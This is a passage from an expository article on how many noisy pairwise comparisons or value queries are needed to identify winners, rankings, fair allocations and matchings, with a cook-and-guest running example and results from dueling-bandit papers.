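The cook could instead ask, "How much is the pie worth to you?" In the noisy version, the person gives the true value with probability 1 − ρ. Otherwise, an adversary who knows everyone's values chooses the answer.

The same lower bounds hold up to constant factors. Suppose a person values the items at 1, 2, …, m, and the alternative raises one item's value to m + 1. Whenever it can, the adversary reports m + 1 in the true instance and the item's old value in the alternative. The cook then sees the same two possible answers in both instances, with their probabilities, ρ and 1 − ρ, swapped. Each question therefore contributes d(ρ, 1 − ρ), just as a comparison does. Because each question concerns only one item, there is no double counting, and Li and colleagues get nm/4 instead of nm/8.

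The cook can get an upper bound by asking each person about each item many times and taking the most frequent answer. With 10 people, 100 items, ρ = 1/4 and δ = 0.05, the paper's formula requires 80 repetitions of each question, or 80,000 questions in total. The table gives the orders of growth for arbitrary lists.

| Type of question | Errors | Lower bound | Enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | none | nm + m log m | nm log(m/n) |
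| Value | none | nm | nm |
| Comparison | probability ρ | nm log(1/δ) + m log(m/δ) | nm log(m/δ) |
| Value | probability ρ | nm log(1/δ) + m log(m/δ) | nm log(m/δ) |

Without errors, asking for values avoids the cost of sorting. With errors, the known bounds are the same for both types of question.

Taking the most frequent answer works because people are assumed to give the exact value most of the time, which is rather generous. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Envy-Free Allocation of Indivisible Goods via Noisy Queries*, assume instead that each answer is the true value plus a normally distributed error, so no number of repetitions reveals it exactly. They also change the goal to finding any division of m items, each worth between 0 and 1, in which neither of two people prefers the other's share.

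The difficulty now depends on the margin g by which, in the best allocation, each person values their own share over the other's. If g is well above m^(1/4), the number of queries needed is of order m^2.5/g², up to logarithmic factors, even for adaptive methods. When g is larger than about m^(3/4), this is fewer than one query per item. The method asks about a random sample of the items and assigns the rest by tossing a coin. The coin tosses favour one person by about √m, so the allocation of the sampled items has to offset that. A round-robin cook can't skip items, because a single misplaced item makes the answer wrong.

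### Choosing a team

Some outcomes are matchings, in which each position gets one candidate and no candidate fills two positions. Suppose the cook wants to hire three people, one each for starters, mains and desserts. In each question, a diner says which of two candidates is better at one course, such as desserts. Ten candidates can form 720 teams, but there are only 135 questions (3 courses × 45 pairs of candidates), and the lemma adds up evidence over the questions.

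Chen, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Combinatorial Pure Exploration for Dueling Bandits*, study this problem for any number of positions ℓ and allow the answer probabilities to differ from one question to another. To compare two teams, they average the probability that the first team's candidate wins at each position over the ℓ positions, counting 1/2 where both teams have the same candidate. A team that scores above 1/2 against every other team is the Condorcet winner, and they assume one exists.

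For each assignment e that is not in the winning team, such as a particular candidate making desserts, let s_e be the shortfall of the best team that includes it. If that team scores 0.45 against the winner, s_e is 0.05. For a special class of instances, Chen and colleagues prove a lower bound of order

Σ_e log(1/δ) / (ℓ² s_e²).

The factor ℓ² comes from the averaging. The proof's alternative instance makes the losing team win by changing the answer probability for only one question, between e and the winning team's candidate for the same position. When ℓ = 3, that question contributes only a third of the average, so its probability has to move by more than 0.15 to make up a shortfall of 0.05. Detecting a change three times as large takes about a ninth as many comparisons, so the lower bound is nine times smaller.

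The part of their upper bound that grows as δ shrinks is at most of order Σ_e (1/s_e²) log(1/δ), apart from a logarithmic factor that depends on the shortfalls. This leaves the bounds up to a factor of ℓ² apart, which is 9 for three positions and 100 for ten. The method first finds a likely winner and then checks it against rival teams. If the hardest rival that includes an assignment differs from the winner in only one position, the check can focus on that position, and the factor ℓ² disappears from that assignment's term. The gap is largest when the hardest rival differs in every position.

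The lower bound also covers rather few cases. All answer probabilities must be close to 1/2, and any team that beats a losing team must include every assignment that the winner has and the losing team lacks. The second condition would usually fail if each position had its own pool of candidates, because replacing only one of a team's two weak members would already produce a better team.

We might instead define the best team as the one with the highest average score against all possible teams, called the Borda winner. It can differ from the Condorcet winner. In an example from the same paper, the Condorcet winner has an average score of 0.615, and another team has 0.64. The Borda winner is easier to analyze because a team's score is the average of separate scores for its members. The cook can estimate a member's score by drawing a team at random and comparing the member with whoever holds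 the same position in that team. Chen and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds for this version under further conditions on the instance. The bounds differ by logarithmic factors and by the square of the graph's "width", a measure of how many assignments may have to change together to turn one valid team into another. It is not known whether the squared width is necessary.

### When both sides have preferences

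If the candidates also have preferences about where they work, the usual goal is a stable matching, in which no candidate and employer would both rather have each other than their assigned partners. There can be several stable matchings, and one of them is best for every candidate.

As in round-robin allocation, the learner needs only part of each preference list. *Probably Correct Optimal Stable Matching under Two-Sided Uncertainty* (Athanasopoulos, George and Dimitrakakis, 2026) gives an example, restated here with two cooks and two restaurants. The first restaurant prefers the first cook, and the second restaurant prefers the second. Matching each restaurant with its preferred cook is stable whatever the cooks prefer, and it is the best stable matching for the cooks unless both would rather swap. So once the learner knows that the first cook prefers the first restaurant, it doesn't need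 to learn the second cook's preference.

Here the learner sees noisy ratings of the matches it tries, not answers to comparisons. *Putting Gale & Shapley to Work* (2024) shows that trying every pair equally often finds a stable matching. Up to logarithmic factors, this method uses a number of samples proportional to the number of pairs divided by the square of the smallest difference between ratings.

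That smallest difference may not affect the outcome, yet the uniform method of *Putting Gale & Shapley to Work* samples the pairs involved as often as any others. Athanasopoulos and colleagues show that the learner only has to resolve enough differences to determine the matching, and these can be much larger. They also prove a lower bound with the familiar term log(1/(2.4δ)), but the factor multiplying it has no explicit formula. They leave open whether any method can match the bound.

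## What changes when some pairs are harder to judge than others?

So far, the guest has mostly erred at the same rate for every pair of dishes. A real guest might choose consistently between lasagne and soup but almost at random between lasagne and curry. Suppose each pair has its own gap, which can be arbitrarily small and which the cook doesn't know.

The only other assumption is that there is a Condorcet winner, a dish that the guest prefers to each of the others with probability above 1/2. The remaining dishes need not form a ranking. A guest might usually choose curry over pie because it is spicier, pie over soup because it is more filling, and soup over curry because it is lighter. The table gives an example, where each entry is the probability that the guest prefers the row dish to the column dish.

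| | Lasagne | Curry | Pie | Soup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasagne | – | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Curry | 0.49 | – | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Pie | 0.49 | 0.3 | – | 0.7 |
| Soup | 0.49 | 0.7 | 0.3 | – |

Lasagne is the Condorcet winner, but it beats each of the other dishes by a gap of only 0.01. The number of questions needed grows as one over the square of the gap, so comparing lasagne with each of the other three takes a constant times 3/0.01² = 30,000 questions. Comparing curry, pie and soup with one another is also enough to identify lasagne. The gaps among them are 0.2, so this takes the same constant times 3/0.2² = 75 questions.

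### One clear defeat is enough

An option that loses to even one other option more often than not cannot be the Condorcet winner. Once the cook is sure that the guest tends to prefer soup to curry, the cook can rule out curry, however well it does against pie. Pie tends to lose to curry and soup tends to lose to pie, which rules them out too and leaves only lasagne.

The lower bound comes from the same observation. For each losing dish, we need an alternative instance in which that dish is the winner. *Ranking-and-Selection with Multiple Correct Answers and Non-Answerable Estimates* (2026) likewise treats a rival that becomes the Condorcet winner as the natural way for an answer to be wrong. To make curry the winner, we raise its chances against lasagne (0.49) and soup (0.3) to just above 1/2 and leave every other pair alone. The change-of-measure lemma then gives

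E[N(curry, lasagne)] · d(0.49, 1/2) + E[N(curry, soup)] · d(0.3, 1/2) ≥ d(δ, 1 − δ),

where N counts the questions about each pair.

An answer about curry and lasagne supplies 0.0002 of evidence on average, and an answer about curry and soup supplies 0.082. Even if the cook asks only the more informative question, it takes at least d(δ, 1 − δ)/0.082 answers to rule out curry, which is 32 for δ = 0.05. As in the earlier bound for the best option, no question counts towards two of these requirements, so we can add them:

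E[τ] ≥ Σ_i d(δ, 1 − δ) / d(1/2 − g_i, 1/2).

The sum runs over all options except the winner, and g_i is the largest gap by which option i loses to any other option. When the gaps and δ are small, each term is about log(1/δ)/(2g_i²). The 2 would be an 8 if the noise rate were known, as with a single pair.

For the four dishes and δ = 0.05, the bound is 97 questions. A cook who compared only lasagne with the others would need at least 39,700.

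Haddenhorst, Bengs and Hüllermeier proved a bound of this kind in *Identification of the Generalized Condorcet Winner in Multi-dueling Bandits* (2021), which also covers questions with more than two options. Saad, Thuot and Verzelen restate it for pairs as ¼ Σ_i log(1/(4δ))/g_i² in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* (2026). Their proof uses the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality and a simpler estimate of the divergence, so the bound for the four dishes is 30 questions instead of 97.

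A cook who knew which three pairs to check could test each with an error probability of δ instead of δ/3. The final answer can be wrong only if a test rules out the true winner, and only one of the three tests can do that.

### What the cook takes on trust

This cook names lasagne as the favourite without asking about it, which is justified only if a Condorcet winner exists. If the guest chose pie over lasagne 51% of the time, every dish would lose to some other dish, but the cook would name lasagne just as confidently. Haddenhorst, Bengs and colleagues (2021) warn in *Testification of Condorcet Winners in dueling bandits* that methods relying on this assumption can name a winner when none exists, without anyone noticing. They study how to test the assumption while searching for the winner.

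In the four-dish example, such a test would raise the lower bound back to about 39,700 questions. If "there is no winner" can be the right answer, it becomes the right answer when lasagne's chance against curry drops to just below 1/2. Ruling out this alternative takes at least 13,250 questions about that pair, and the same is true for lasagne against pie and lasagne against soup. Assuming that a winner exists therefore reduces the bound by a factor of about 400 here.

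### The defeats have to be found

The figure of 97 also applies to a cook who has guessed correctly where the clear defeats are. Finding them is quick with four dishes, but with 1,000 dishes, each of which loses clearly to only one other, the cook might have to compare each one with hundreds of others.

Karnin (2016), in *Verification Based Solution for Structured MAB Problems*, showed that this search adds little to the expected number of questions if δ is small enough. Karnin's method first explores with modest reliability to guess the winner and a strong opponent for each of the other options, then verifies the guesses with error probability δ. If verification fails, the method explores again for longer. Only the verification has to be this reliable, so as δ goes to zero with K fixed, the expected number of questions is of order log(1/δ) Σ_i 1/g_i², the same order as the lower bound.

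However, part of Karnin's guarantee doesn't depend on δ and grows at least as fast as K². With 1,000 options and gaps of at most 0.2, this part is on the order of 25 million comparisons or more. At δ = 0.05, that is much larger than the part that matches the lower bound.

Saad and colleagues worked out how much of the search is unavoidable. For each option i other than the winner, list the opponents that beat it, from the clearest defeat to the narrowest, and let g_i(s) be the gap in the sth defeat on the list. The cook doesn't have to find the clearest defeat, so suppose that any of the first s_i will do. The number of questions then has two parts:

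- certification: Σ_i log(1/δ) / g_i(s_i)²
- exploration: Σ_i K / (s_i g_i(s_i)²) + max_i K log(1/δ) / (s_i g_i(s_i)²)

Certification means confirming, with error probability δ, that the chosen opponents beat their options. Exploration means finding those opponents. A randomly chosen opponent is among the s_i that beat option i most clearly with probability about s_i/K, so the cook has to try about K/s_i opponents and needs about 1/g_i(s_i)² questions per opponent to recognize a clear defeat.

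The last term accounts for the chance that a search runs long through bad luck. It contains a maximum instead of a sum because the searches rarely all run long at once. If the total is unusually large, the most likely reason is that the hardest search ran long.

The choice of s_i is a trade-off. Suppose there are 1,000 options, and each one except the winner loses to one opponent by 0.2, to 99 others by 0.05, and to the rest by almost nothing. If we ignore constants and logarithmic factors, looking for the single clearest defeat takes about 25,000 + 50 log(1/δ) questions per option, while accepting any of the 100 clearest takes about 4,000 + 404 log(1/δ). At δ = 0.05 the totals are about 25,150 and 5,210, so the cook should accept any of the 100. Looking for the single clearest defeat takes fewer questions only if δ is below about 2 × 10⁻²⁶.

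Saad and colleagues give a method that finds the best compromise without knowing the gaps. With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to logarithmic factors, it needs no more questions than testing the winner directly or than exploration and certification combined at the best values of s_i, whichever takes fewer.

The method works in rounds. For each remaining option, the cook looks for an opponent that clearly beats it, including among options already eliminated, and estimates the gap. The cook also estimates how the option does in its weaker match-ups against the other remaining options. This second score helps keep the true winner from being eliminated when one rival is nearly tied with it, because the search for a strong opponent then provides little information about the winner. After each round, the cook drops the eighth of the options with the lowest combined scores.

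The cook stops asking questions if the scores show that every dropped option was clearly beaten, or if direct tests show that the last remaining option beats every other. If neither check succeeds, the cook starts again with twice as many questions.

### Hiding the clear defeats

Saad and colleagues prove that exploration is unavoidable by constructing instances in which the learner can't tell in advance which opponent clearly beats each losing option. They take an instance with a winner and, for each losing option, shuffle its losing gaps among the opponents that beat it. Each option still loses to the same opponents and has the same set of gaps.

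The next step is to pick one losing option, k, and set all its losing gaps to zero, so that it ties with every opponent that used to beat it. Now neither k nor the old winner loses to anything. A tiny change to the answer probabilities would make k the winner, and a tiny change in the other direction would make the old winner the only unbeaten option. After any fixed number of questions, the data look almost the same in all three cases, so whichever option the learner announces would be wrong in one of them. Therefore, for any fixed Q, a δ-correct method stops within Q questions on the tied instance with probability at most 2δ.

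Let Q be large enough that, on every shuffled instance, the method stops within Q questions with probability at least 1 − δ. On the tied instance, it is very unlikely to stop that soon. By the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, the divergence between the distributions of the first Q answers in the shuffled and tied cases must therefore be at least log(1/(6δ)).

The proof measures this divergence under the tied instance, which is the opposite direction from the lemma. On the tied instance, all of k's losing gaps are zero, so the answers contain no trace of where the clear defeats were hidden, and the learner's questions can't depend on the shuffle. Averaged over all shuffles, a question about k and an opponent that beats it therefore supplies evidence proportional to k's average squared losing gap. If m_k opponents beat k, this gives

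Q ≥ (1/3) · log(1/(6δ)) · m_k / (the sum of the squares of k's losing gaps).

Suppose 500 opponents beat k, one of them by 0.2 and the rest by almost nothing. The last factor is then 500/0.04 = 12,500. For a learner who knew which opponent to use, it would be 1/0.04 = 25.

This bound covers the search for one option's defeat, and we can choose k to be the option whose defeat is hardest to find. The learner also has to find a defeat for every other losing option. If the learner asks Q questions in total, at most a quarter of any group of these options can receive more than four times the group's average share, so at least three quarters receive no more than that. Saad and colleagues use this to derive a second bound on Q, of order Σ_i m_i / (the sum of the squares of i's losing gaps), divided by log K.

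Together with a bound for certification, these results match the method's guarantee up to logarithmic factors. They apply to the hardest arrangement of the gaps, because a learner who happened to try the right opponents first would finish sooner. They also assume that no gap exceeds 1/4.

### Average runs and unlucky runs

Karnin's guarantee is for the average number of questions, while Q is the number that the method stays within on all but a fraction δ of runs. The guarantee therefore does not contradict this lower bound, even though its count of search questions does not grow with log(1/δ) when δ is very small.

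Suppose a search takes 1,000 questions and misses the clear defeat one time in a hundred. When it misses, the cook notices and searches again. On average, the cook asks 1,010 questions in all. But to stay within a fixed total with probability 1 − 10⁻¹⁰, the cook has to allow for five searches, or 5,000 questions. A probability of 1 − 10⁻²⁰ requires ten searches. The total the cook must allow for keeps growing as δ shrinks, while the average stays at 1,010.

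The average number of questions and its upper tail differ most when one option is much harder to rule out than the others. If that option clearly loses to only one other, by a gap g, a method that searches and then verifies needs roughly (K + log(1/δ))/g² questions on average and roughly K log(1/δ)/g² in the upper tail. As δ goes to zero, the upper tail approaches K times the average, the largest difference that Saad and colleagues describe.

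However, the ratio gets close to K only when log(1/δ) is much larger than K. With 1,000 options, δ must be far below 10⁻⁴³⁴. The ratio in this example is about 23 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ and about 3 at δ = 0.05. For a cook with an ordinary error target, the average is therefore a reasonable guide to the upper tail.

### How the methods compare

Maiti, Boczar and colleagues developed another method in *Near-Optimal Pure Exploration in Matrix Games* (2024). It uses the fact that the winner is the only option whose gaps are all positive. With high probability, the number of comparisons it needs is of the order of log(1/δ) times the sum of 1/gap² over the winner's gaps. This is the best possible order if the winner is every other option's strongest opponent. This number can be far more than necessary when the winner wins narrowly and the others beat one another clearly, as in the four-dish example. The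 table gives the three guarantees for that example, without constants or logarithmic factors.

| Method | What it limits | Guarantee | δ = 0.05 | δ = 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnin | average | 75 log(1/δ) + 30,225 | 30,450 | 31,950 |
| Maiti and colleagues | upper tail | 30,000 log(1/δ) | 89,900 | 690,800 |
| Saad and colleagues | upper tail | 175 log(1/δ) + 300 | 820 | 4,330 |

The table leaves out large factors, such as a logarithm to the sixth power in the guarantee of Saad and colleagues. It therefore shows how the guarantees depend on the gaps, but not how many questions a cook would ask.

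Saad and colleagues also ran the three methods on artificial instances in which many pairs of losing options are tied and the rest have a clear gap. In one, with 128 options and δ = 0.1, the winner beats every other option by at least 0.05, and a fifth of the pairs of losing options have a gap of 0.3. The median number of questions was 1.95 million for their own method, 4.00 million for Karnin's and 8.42 million for that of Maiti and colleagues. Each method found the winner in all ten runs.

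With 64 options, Karnin's method became competitive as the clear gaps widened, because strong opponents were then easy to find and verify. As the number of options rose from 100 to 900, the number of questions it needed grew much faster than the new method's, as the theory predicts.

The new method also did well where the theory gives it no clear advantage. In one test, 200 options followed the Bradley-Terry model, in which a hidden score for each option determines every gap and the best option is always the strongest opponent for each of the others. At one level of difficulty, the new method averaged 840,000 questions, while the method of Maiti and colleagues averaged 5.3 million. The guarantee for Maiti and colleagues' method has the best possible order here, so the difference must come from constants and logarithmic factors.

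These factors matter for all three methods. For the instance with 128 options, the lower bound from clear defeats is only about 1,160 questions. The lower bound for a cook who guessed the winner and tested it directly against every other option is at most 45,000. All three methods used millions, even though Saad and colleagues had already adjusted a constant in each method on this same instance to compensate for overly conservative theory. The lower bounds show how the number of questions should change with the gaps, but they poorly estimate how many questions the current methods use.

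### Learning without serving bad dishes

If the guest has to eat both dishes to compare them, the cook would rather not serve bad ones. *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem* (Komiyama, Honda and colleagues, 2015) studies this version of the problem, in which the cook asks one question in each of T rounds. The regret of a question is the average of the gaps by which the winner beats each of the two dishes served. The cook can avoid regret by serving the winner as both dishes, but learns nothing from that comparison.

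The bound applies to the same class of methods as Lai and Robbins's theorem, and log T again takes the place of log(1/δ). To rule out option i by comparing it with an opponent j that beats it, the learner needs about log T / d(q_ij, 1/2) questions, where q_ij is the probability that the guest prefers i to j. Multiplying by the regret per question and choosing the best opponent for each i gives, for large T,

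regret ≥ log T · Σ_i min_j (Δ_wi + Δ_wj) / (2 d(q_ij, 1/2)),

where w is the winner, Δ_wi is the gap by which it beats i, and the minimum is over the opponents that beat i. Komiyama and colleagues prove that the same bound holds for a learner who knows that the options have a consistent order.

The best opponent is now the one that gives the most evidence per unit of regret. In the four-dish example, comparing curry with soup incurs a regret of 0.01, twice that of comparing curry with lasagne, but gives about 400 times as much evidence. Using the cycle reduces the bound from 75 log T to 0.36 log T.

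Such strong cycles seem to be uncommon in practice, at least in the search-engine data that Komiyama and colleagues examined. In their table of preferences among six ways of ranking search results, the winner beats the fourth option with probability 0.54, and the second option beats the fourth with probability 0.55. A learner who only wants to identify the winner therefore does better to compare the fourth option with the second, since each answer gives about 56% more evidence than a comparison with the winner. But each of those comparisons also adds more than twice the regret, so a learner who wants to keep regret low does better to compare the fourth option with the winner.

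The gain for identification is also small here. The sum of one over the squared gap for all five losing options is 1,590 when the winner is the only opponent and 1,365 with the strongest opponents, which is 14% less. In another set of 16 ranking methods, an opponent other than the winner occasionally kept regret lower, but the difference was below 1.2% on average.

Komiyama and colleagues also give the first method whose regret matches the lower bound, including the constant. For each option, the learner measures the evidence that it loses to some other option. It takes each opponent that appears to beat the option, multiplies the number of comparisons between the two by the divergence of the observed win rate from 1/2, and adds up the results. An option remains a candidate until this total exceeds that of the likeliest winner by more than about log t after t rounds. The simplest version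 compares each candidate mainly with the likeliest winner. To match the bound on every instance, the learner also has to estimate the best opponent to compare each option with, so it samples every pair on the order of log log t times.

### When some questions cost more than others

Comparisons can also differ in cost. *Cost-Aware Best Arm Identification via Dueling Feedback* (Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair, 2026) is motivated by the problem of choosing the best large language model from people's comparisons of the models' answers, where some models are much more expensive to run than others. Each option i has a known cost c_i, and comparing options i and j costs c_i + c_j.

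To derive the lower bound, we divide the evidence from each answer by its cost. If δ is small, the expected total cost is at least

log(1/(4δ)) · Σ_i 1 / max_j [d(q_ij, 1/2) / (c_i + c_j)],

where j again runs over the opponents that beat i. With equal costs, this is the earlier bound in a slightly looser form.

The cheapest way to rule out an option may therefore take more comparisons than a more expensive one. Suppose the guest prefers lasagne to pie with probability 0.7 and curry to pie with probability 0.6, and that a portion of lasagne costs 9 while the others cost 1. For δ = 0.05, ruling out pie takes at least 32 comparisons with lasagne, at a cost of 322, or 132 with curry, at a cost of 263, so the cook should use curry.

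The best shares of questions have an explicit formula here, unlike in most bounds that allow for every alternative at once, because the cook can treat each losing option separately and compare it with its best opponent. Gharat and colleagues use the formula in a version of Track-and-Stop, which computes the shares directly from the estimated preferences and the known costs. In the limit as δ goes to zero, the ratio of the algorithm's total cost to log(1/δ) is almost surely no higher than the lower bound's.

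They tested the method on data from Chatbot Arena, a platform where people compare the answers of two models, for tasks including text, images and search. They report that the real datasets they examined have a Condorcet winner. With δ = 10⁻¹⁰ and 100 runs per dataset, the method always cost less than ordinary Track-and-Stop, which ignores prices. A variant with the same sampling rule but a stopping rule based on confidence intervals for the preferences cost even less.

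## Do models of human choice reduce the number of comparisons?

When every pair has its own gap, ten meals have 45 unknown probabilities. A model of choice relates these probabilities to one another. In the 1952 Bradley-Terry model, each meal has a hidden weight (the exponential of its score), and the probability that the guest prefers lasagne to curry is lasagne's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. If lasagne has a weight of 5 and curry 4, the probability is 5/9. In Louis Thurstone's 1927 model, the guest's liking for each meal varies from moment to moment, following a bell curve around a fixed average, and the guest picks whichever meal they like more at the time.

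In most cases, knowing that the guest follows one of these models only slightly reduces the number of questions the cook needs to ask. This may be surprising, because in either model ten hidden scores determine all 45 probabilities, so an answer about lasagne and soup also helps to predict how lasagne would do against curry.

### Borda scores

To measure how much a model reduces the number of comparisons, we need a goal that is defined with or without the model. In *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help*, Heckel, Shah and colleagues (2016) rank options by their Borda scores. An option's Borda score is the probability that it beats an opponent drawn at random from the other options, and the option with the highest score is the Borda winner. In the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models, Borda scores put the options in the same order as the hidden scores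 do.

Suppose lasagne, curry and soup have Bradley-Terry weights of 5, 4 and 3. Lasagne beats curry with probability 5/9 and soup with probability 5/8, so its Borda score is 0.590. Curry's is 0.508 and soup's is 0.402.

Comparing a dish with a random opponent is like playing a slot machine that pays out with probability equal to the dish's Borda score. Heckel and colleagues' method compares every undecided option with a random opponent in each round, and stops asking about an option once it is clearly inside or outside the top k. The method uses no model. Write b_i for the Borda score of the option in ith place. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of comparisons it needs is of order

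Σ_{i ≤ k} 1/(b_i − b_{k+1})² + Σ_{i > k} 1/(b_k − b_i)².

A lower bound of the same form follows from the change-of-measure lemma. To move an option into the top k, the alternative instance raises its probability of beating each opponent by its shortfall in Borda score. If the original probabilities all lie between 3/8 and 5/8, each answer about that option provides evidence of at most 16 × shortfall². The cook therefore needs at least log(1/(2δ))/(16 × shortfall²) questions about that option. Each question involves two options, so the total is at least half the sum of these minimums.

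### Building the alternative inside the model

This lower bound applies to a cook whose method works for every table of probabilities. If the cook knows that the guest follows the Bradley-Terry model, the method only has to be right on Bradley-Terry instances. The lower-bound argument can then use only those instances as alternatives, and the alternative just described is usually not one of them.

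With the three dishes, we would make soup the winner by adding 0.188 to its chances of beating lasagne and of beating curry. The odds on soup would become 1.291 against lasagne and 1.611 against curry. In a Bradley-Terry instance, the odds on lasagne against curry would then have to be 1.611/1.291 = 1.248, but they are still 5 to 4, or 1.25. The proof can't use this alternative because it is not a Bradley-Terry instance, although it is very close to one.

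Heckel and colleagues instead change the hidden scores. They raise soup's weight to 5 and lower lasagne's to slightly less than 5, so that soup comes first. Lowering lasagne's weight complicates the proof because it also changes the probability that lasagne is chosen over each other dish, so questions that don't involve soup can supply evidence too. They lower it so little that these questions supply at most a thousandth of the required evidence, and the rest has to come from questions about soup.

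In the three-dish example, a question comparing soup with either of the other dishes provides about 0.032 of evidence. With δ = 0.05, the cook must therefore ask at least 82 questions about soup on average, even if the cook knows that the guest follows the Bradley-Terry model.

We can relate this evidence to the Borda gap because the steepest and flattest slopes of the logistic curve limit how much a change in hidden score can change a probability. If all probabilities lie between 3/8 and 5/8, the cook needs at least 0.164 log(1/(2δ))/gap² questions about each option, where the gap is the one in the sum above. If the probabilities lie between 1/4 and 3/4, the constant 0.164 becomes 0.07.

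The bound for a cook who knows the model therefore matches the guarantee for a method that uses no model, up to constants and logarithmic factors. Heckel and colleagues also show that assuming the model doesn't remove the hard cases, because for any table of probabilities bounded away from 0 and 1, some Bradley-Terry instance has the same Borda scores.

Reducing the constant factor can still be useful. If the cook wants to name only the favourite of the three dishes with δ = 0.05, the combined max-min bound is about 765 questions without the model and about 500 with it.

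### When answers are almost certain

A model may help much more when the guest rarely errs, because the constant in the lower bound shrinks as probabilities approach 0 or 1. If the hidden scores are so far apart that the better option almost always wins, a cook who knows the model can sort the options with on the order of K log K comparisons. The method based on random opponents needs on the order of K² log K, because neighbouring options get different results only when compared with each other, and random draws rarely pair them.

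Heckel and colleagues simulated both situations with ten options. Their method used fewer comparisons than two methods designed for models such as Bradley-Terry, unless the largest probability was close to 1. When they replaced a fraction of the Bradley-Terry probabilities with random numbers, the failure rates of the two model-based methods rose sharply, while their method, which assumes no model, stayed accurate. A cook who relies on a model therefore risks wrong answers and usually saves few comparisons.

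### Differences that show against only a few opponents

Other kinds of structure can save much more. *Sparse Dueling Bandits* (Jamieson, Katariya and colleagues, 2015) gives two examples that have almost the same Borda scores but require very different numbers of comparisons. Suppose there are 80 dishes, and two leading dishes each beat the other 78 about 75% of the time. In the first example, the leaders differ only in their results against one dish, which the better leader beats 95% of the time instead of 75%. In the second, the better leader's chance of winning is only about 0.25 percentage points higher, but against every dish.

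Suppose the cook knows the table of probabilities but not which dish belongs to which row. In the first example, the cook can find the two leaders by comparing each dish with a modest number of random opponents, then compare both leaders with every other dish a fixed number of times. The leaders' chances of winning differ greatly against one opponent, which shows which leader is better. This takes on the order of K log K comparisons. The second example needs at least on the order of K² comparisons, because the leaders' chances differ at most slightly against any opponent.

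A cook who doesn't know about this structure can't benefit from it. Jamieson and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons needed to identify the Borda winner is at least of order log(1/δ) Σ 1/gap², which is of order K² in both examples. The theorem covers only probabilities between 3/8 and 5/8, so it doesn't strictly apply to either example.

They also give a method that assumes two leading options differ mainly against a few opponents. It looks for the opponents against which two options differ most, and can eliminate an option on those results alone. On two web-search datasets, it made no errors and needed as few as half the comparisons that the same method needed without this rule. However, they used a much smaller safety margin than their theorem requires, and they removed one option from the first dataset because its score was very close to the best and it didn't fit the assumption.

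### When nobody beats everybody

The first of those datasets has no Condorcet winner, and in the second, the Condorcet winner has the second-highest Borda score. Jamieson and colleagues argue that the Borda winner can be the better choice even when both exist. For example, one T-shirt design might beat every other by 51% to 49%, while another has a higher Borda score because it loses narrowly to that design but beats all the rest every time.

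We could also choose an option that beats the most others, called a Copeland winner. Unlike a Condorcet winner, one always exists, though there may be several. In the cycle from the previous section, the guest prefers curry to pie, pie to soup and soup to curry, each with probability 0.7. Each dish beats one other, so all three are Copeland winners and the cook may name any of them.

The cook still has to ask questions, because reversing one preference in the cycle can leave only one right answer. If the guest preferred pie to curry, pie would beat both other dishes. If the guest preferred soup to pie, soup would. The cook has to rule out both possibilities before naming curry, but doesn't need to compare soup with curry, because curry remains a right answer whichever of those two the guest prefers.

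Naming a Copeland winner of the cycle therefore requires confirming two contests. The cook may name different dishes in different runs, so we apply the lemma to all three possible reversals and add the results. For δ = 0.05, the bound is 50 questions, compared with 32 for one contest with the same gap. As δ shrinks, the ratio of the two bounds approaches 2.

The Borda scores in this cycle are all exactly 1/2. An arbitrarily small change would make any one of the dishes the only Borda winner, so no finite number of questions is enough to name one reliably. When some contests are nearly even but the Borda scores are far apart, counting wins is harder, because it takes many questions to settle the close contests. Far fewer are needed to find the dish with the highest Borda score.

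Identifying a Copeland winner can also take more comparisons than identifying a Condorcet winner when there are many options. A Copeland winner may have some defeats, so an alternative set of preferences only has to reverse enough of another option's defeats to put that option ahead. Suppose a dish has seven defeats and would take the lead if three of them were reversed. One confirmed defeat would rule it out as a Condorcet winner, but ruling it out as a Copeland winner takes five, because only two defeats are then left that could be reversed. The cook also has to check enough of the leader's wins.

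In *Copeland Dueling Bandit Problem* (2016), Komiyama, Honda and Nakagawa derived the corresponding lower bound on regret for a learner that collects reward over many rounds. They gave a method that matches the bound in the long run, but didn't know whether it could run efficiently, so they added a faster version with its own guarantee.

### Allowing a few mistakes in the top group

The cook can save more comparisons by accepting a slightly wrong answer. *Approximate Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (Heckel, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2018) studies how to find the top k options when up to h of the k may be wrong.

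Most comparisons in an exact search involve options near the boundary, whose scores are very close. If h mistakes are allowed, the cook only has to separate options at least h places above the boundary from those at least h places below it. When neighbouring Borda scores differ by about 1/K, the number of comparisons falls from order K² to order K²/h, up to logarithmic factors. For the top 100 of 1,000 options, allowing ten mistakes reduces the number of comparisons by a factor of about ten.

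When Heckel and colleagues simulated finding the top 35 of 263 environmental proposals for New York City, using data from a survey, the number of comparisons fell roughly in proportion to the number of mistakes allowed. They also prove a lower bound for methods that treat all options alike. It matches their method's guarantee up to logarithmic factors if the guarantee allows three times as many mistakes as the bound. The bound holds even for methods designed for a known model such as Bradley-Terry, so assuming a model does little to reduce the number of comparisons further for approximate rankings either, provided that the comparison probabilities stay away from 0 and 1.

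The match can fail when many options are nearly tied around the boundary. If nearly all the clear cases are easy to recognize, the cook can assign the rest at random and still stay within the allowed number of mistakes. The paper's method may instead use a very large number of comparisons trying to separate a few of them.

### Exact rankings with unknown gaps

For a full ranking with no mistakes, the hardest comparisons are usually between neighbours. Ren, Liu and Shroff (2019), in *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking from Noisy Comparisons*, assume that the options have a consistent order but that every pair has its own unknown gap. Let g_i be the smaller of the gaps between option i and its neighbours in the ranking. Up to constant factors, their lower bound is

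Σ_i (1/g_i²) · (log log(1/g_i) + log(1/δ)) + min Σ_i (1/g_i²) log(1/x_i),

where the minimum is over positive numbers x_i that add up to at most 1.

The log log term accounts for the extra comparisons needed when a gap is unknown, as with a single pair. It holds for almost all gap sizes, with exceptions like those Chen and Li described. Ren and colleagues originally stated it without exceptions, but corrected this after Björn Haddenhorst pointed out the problem.

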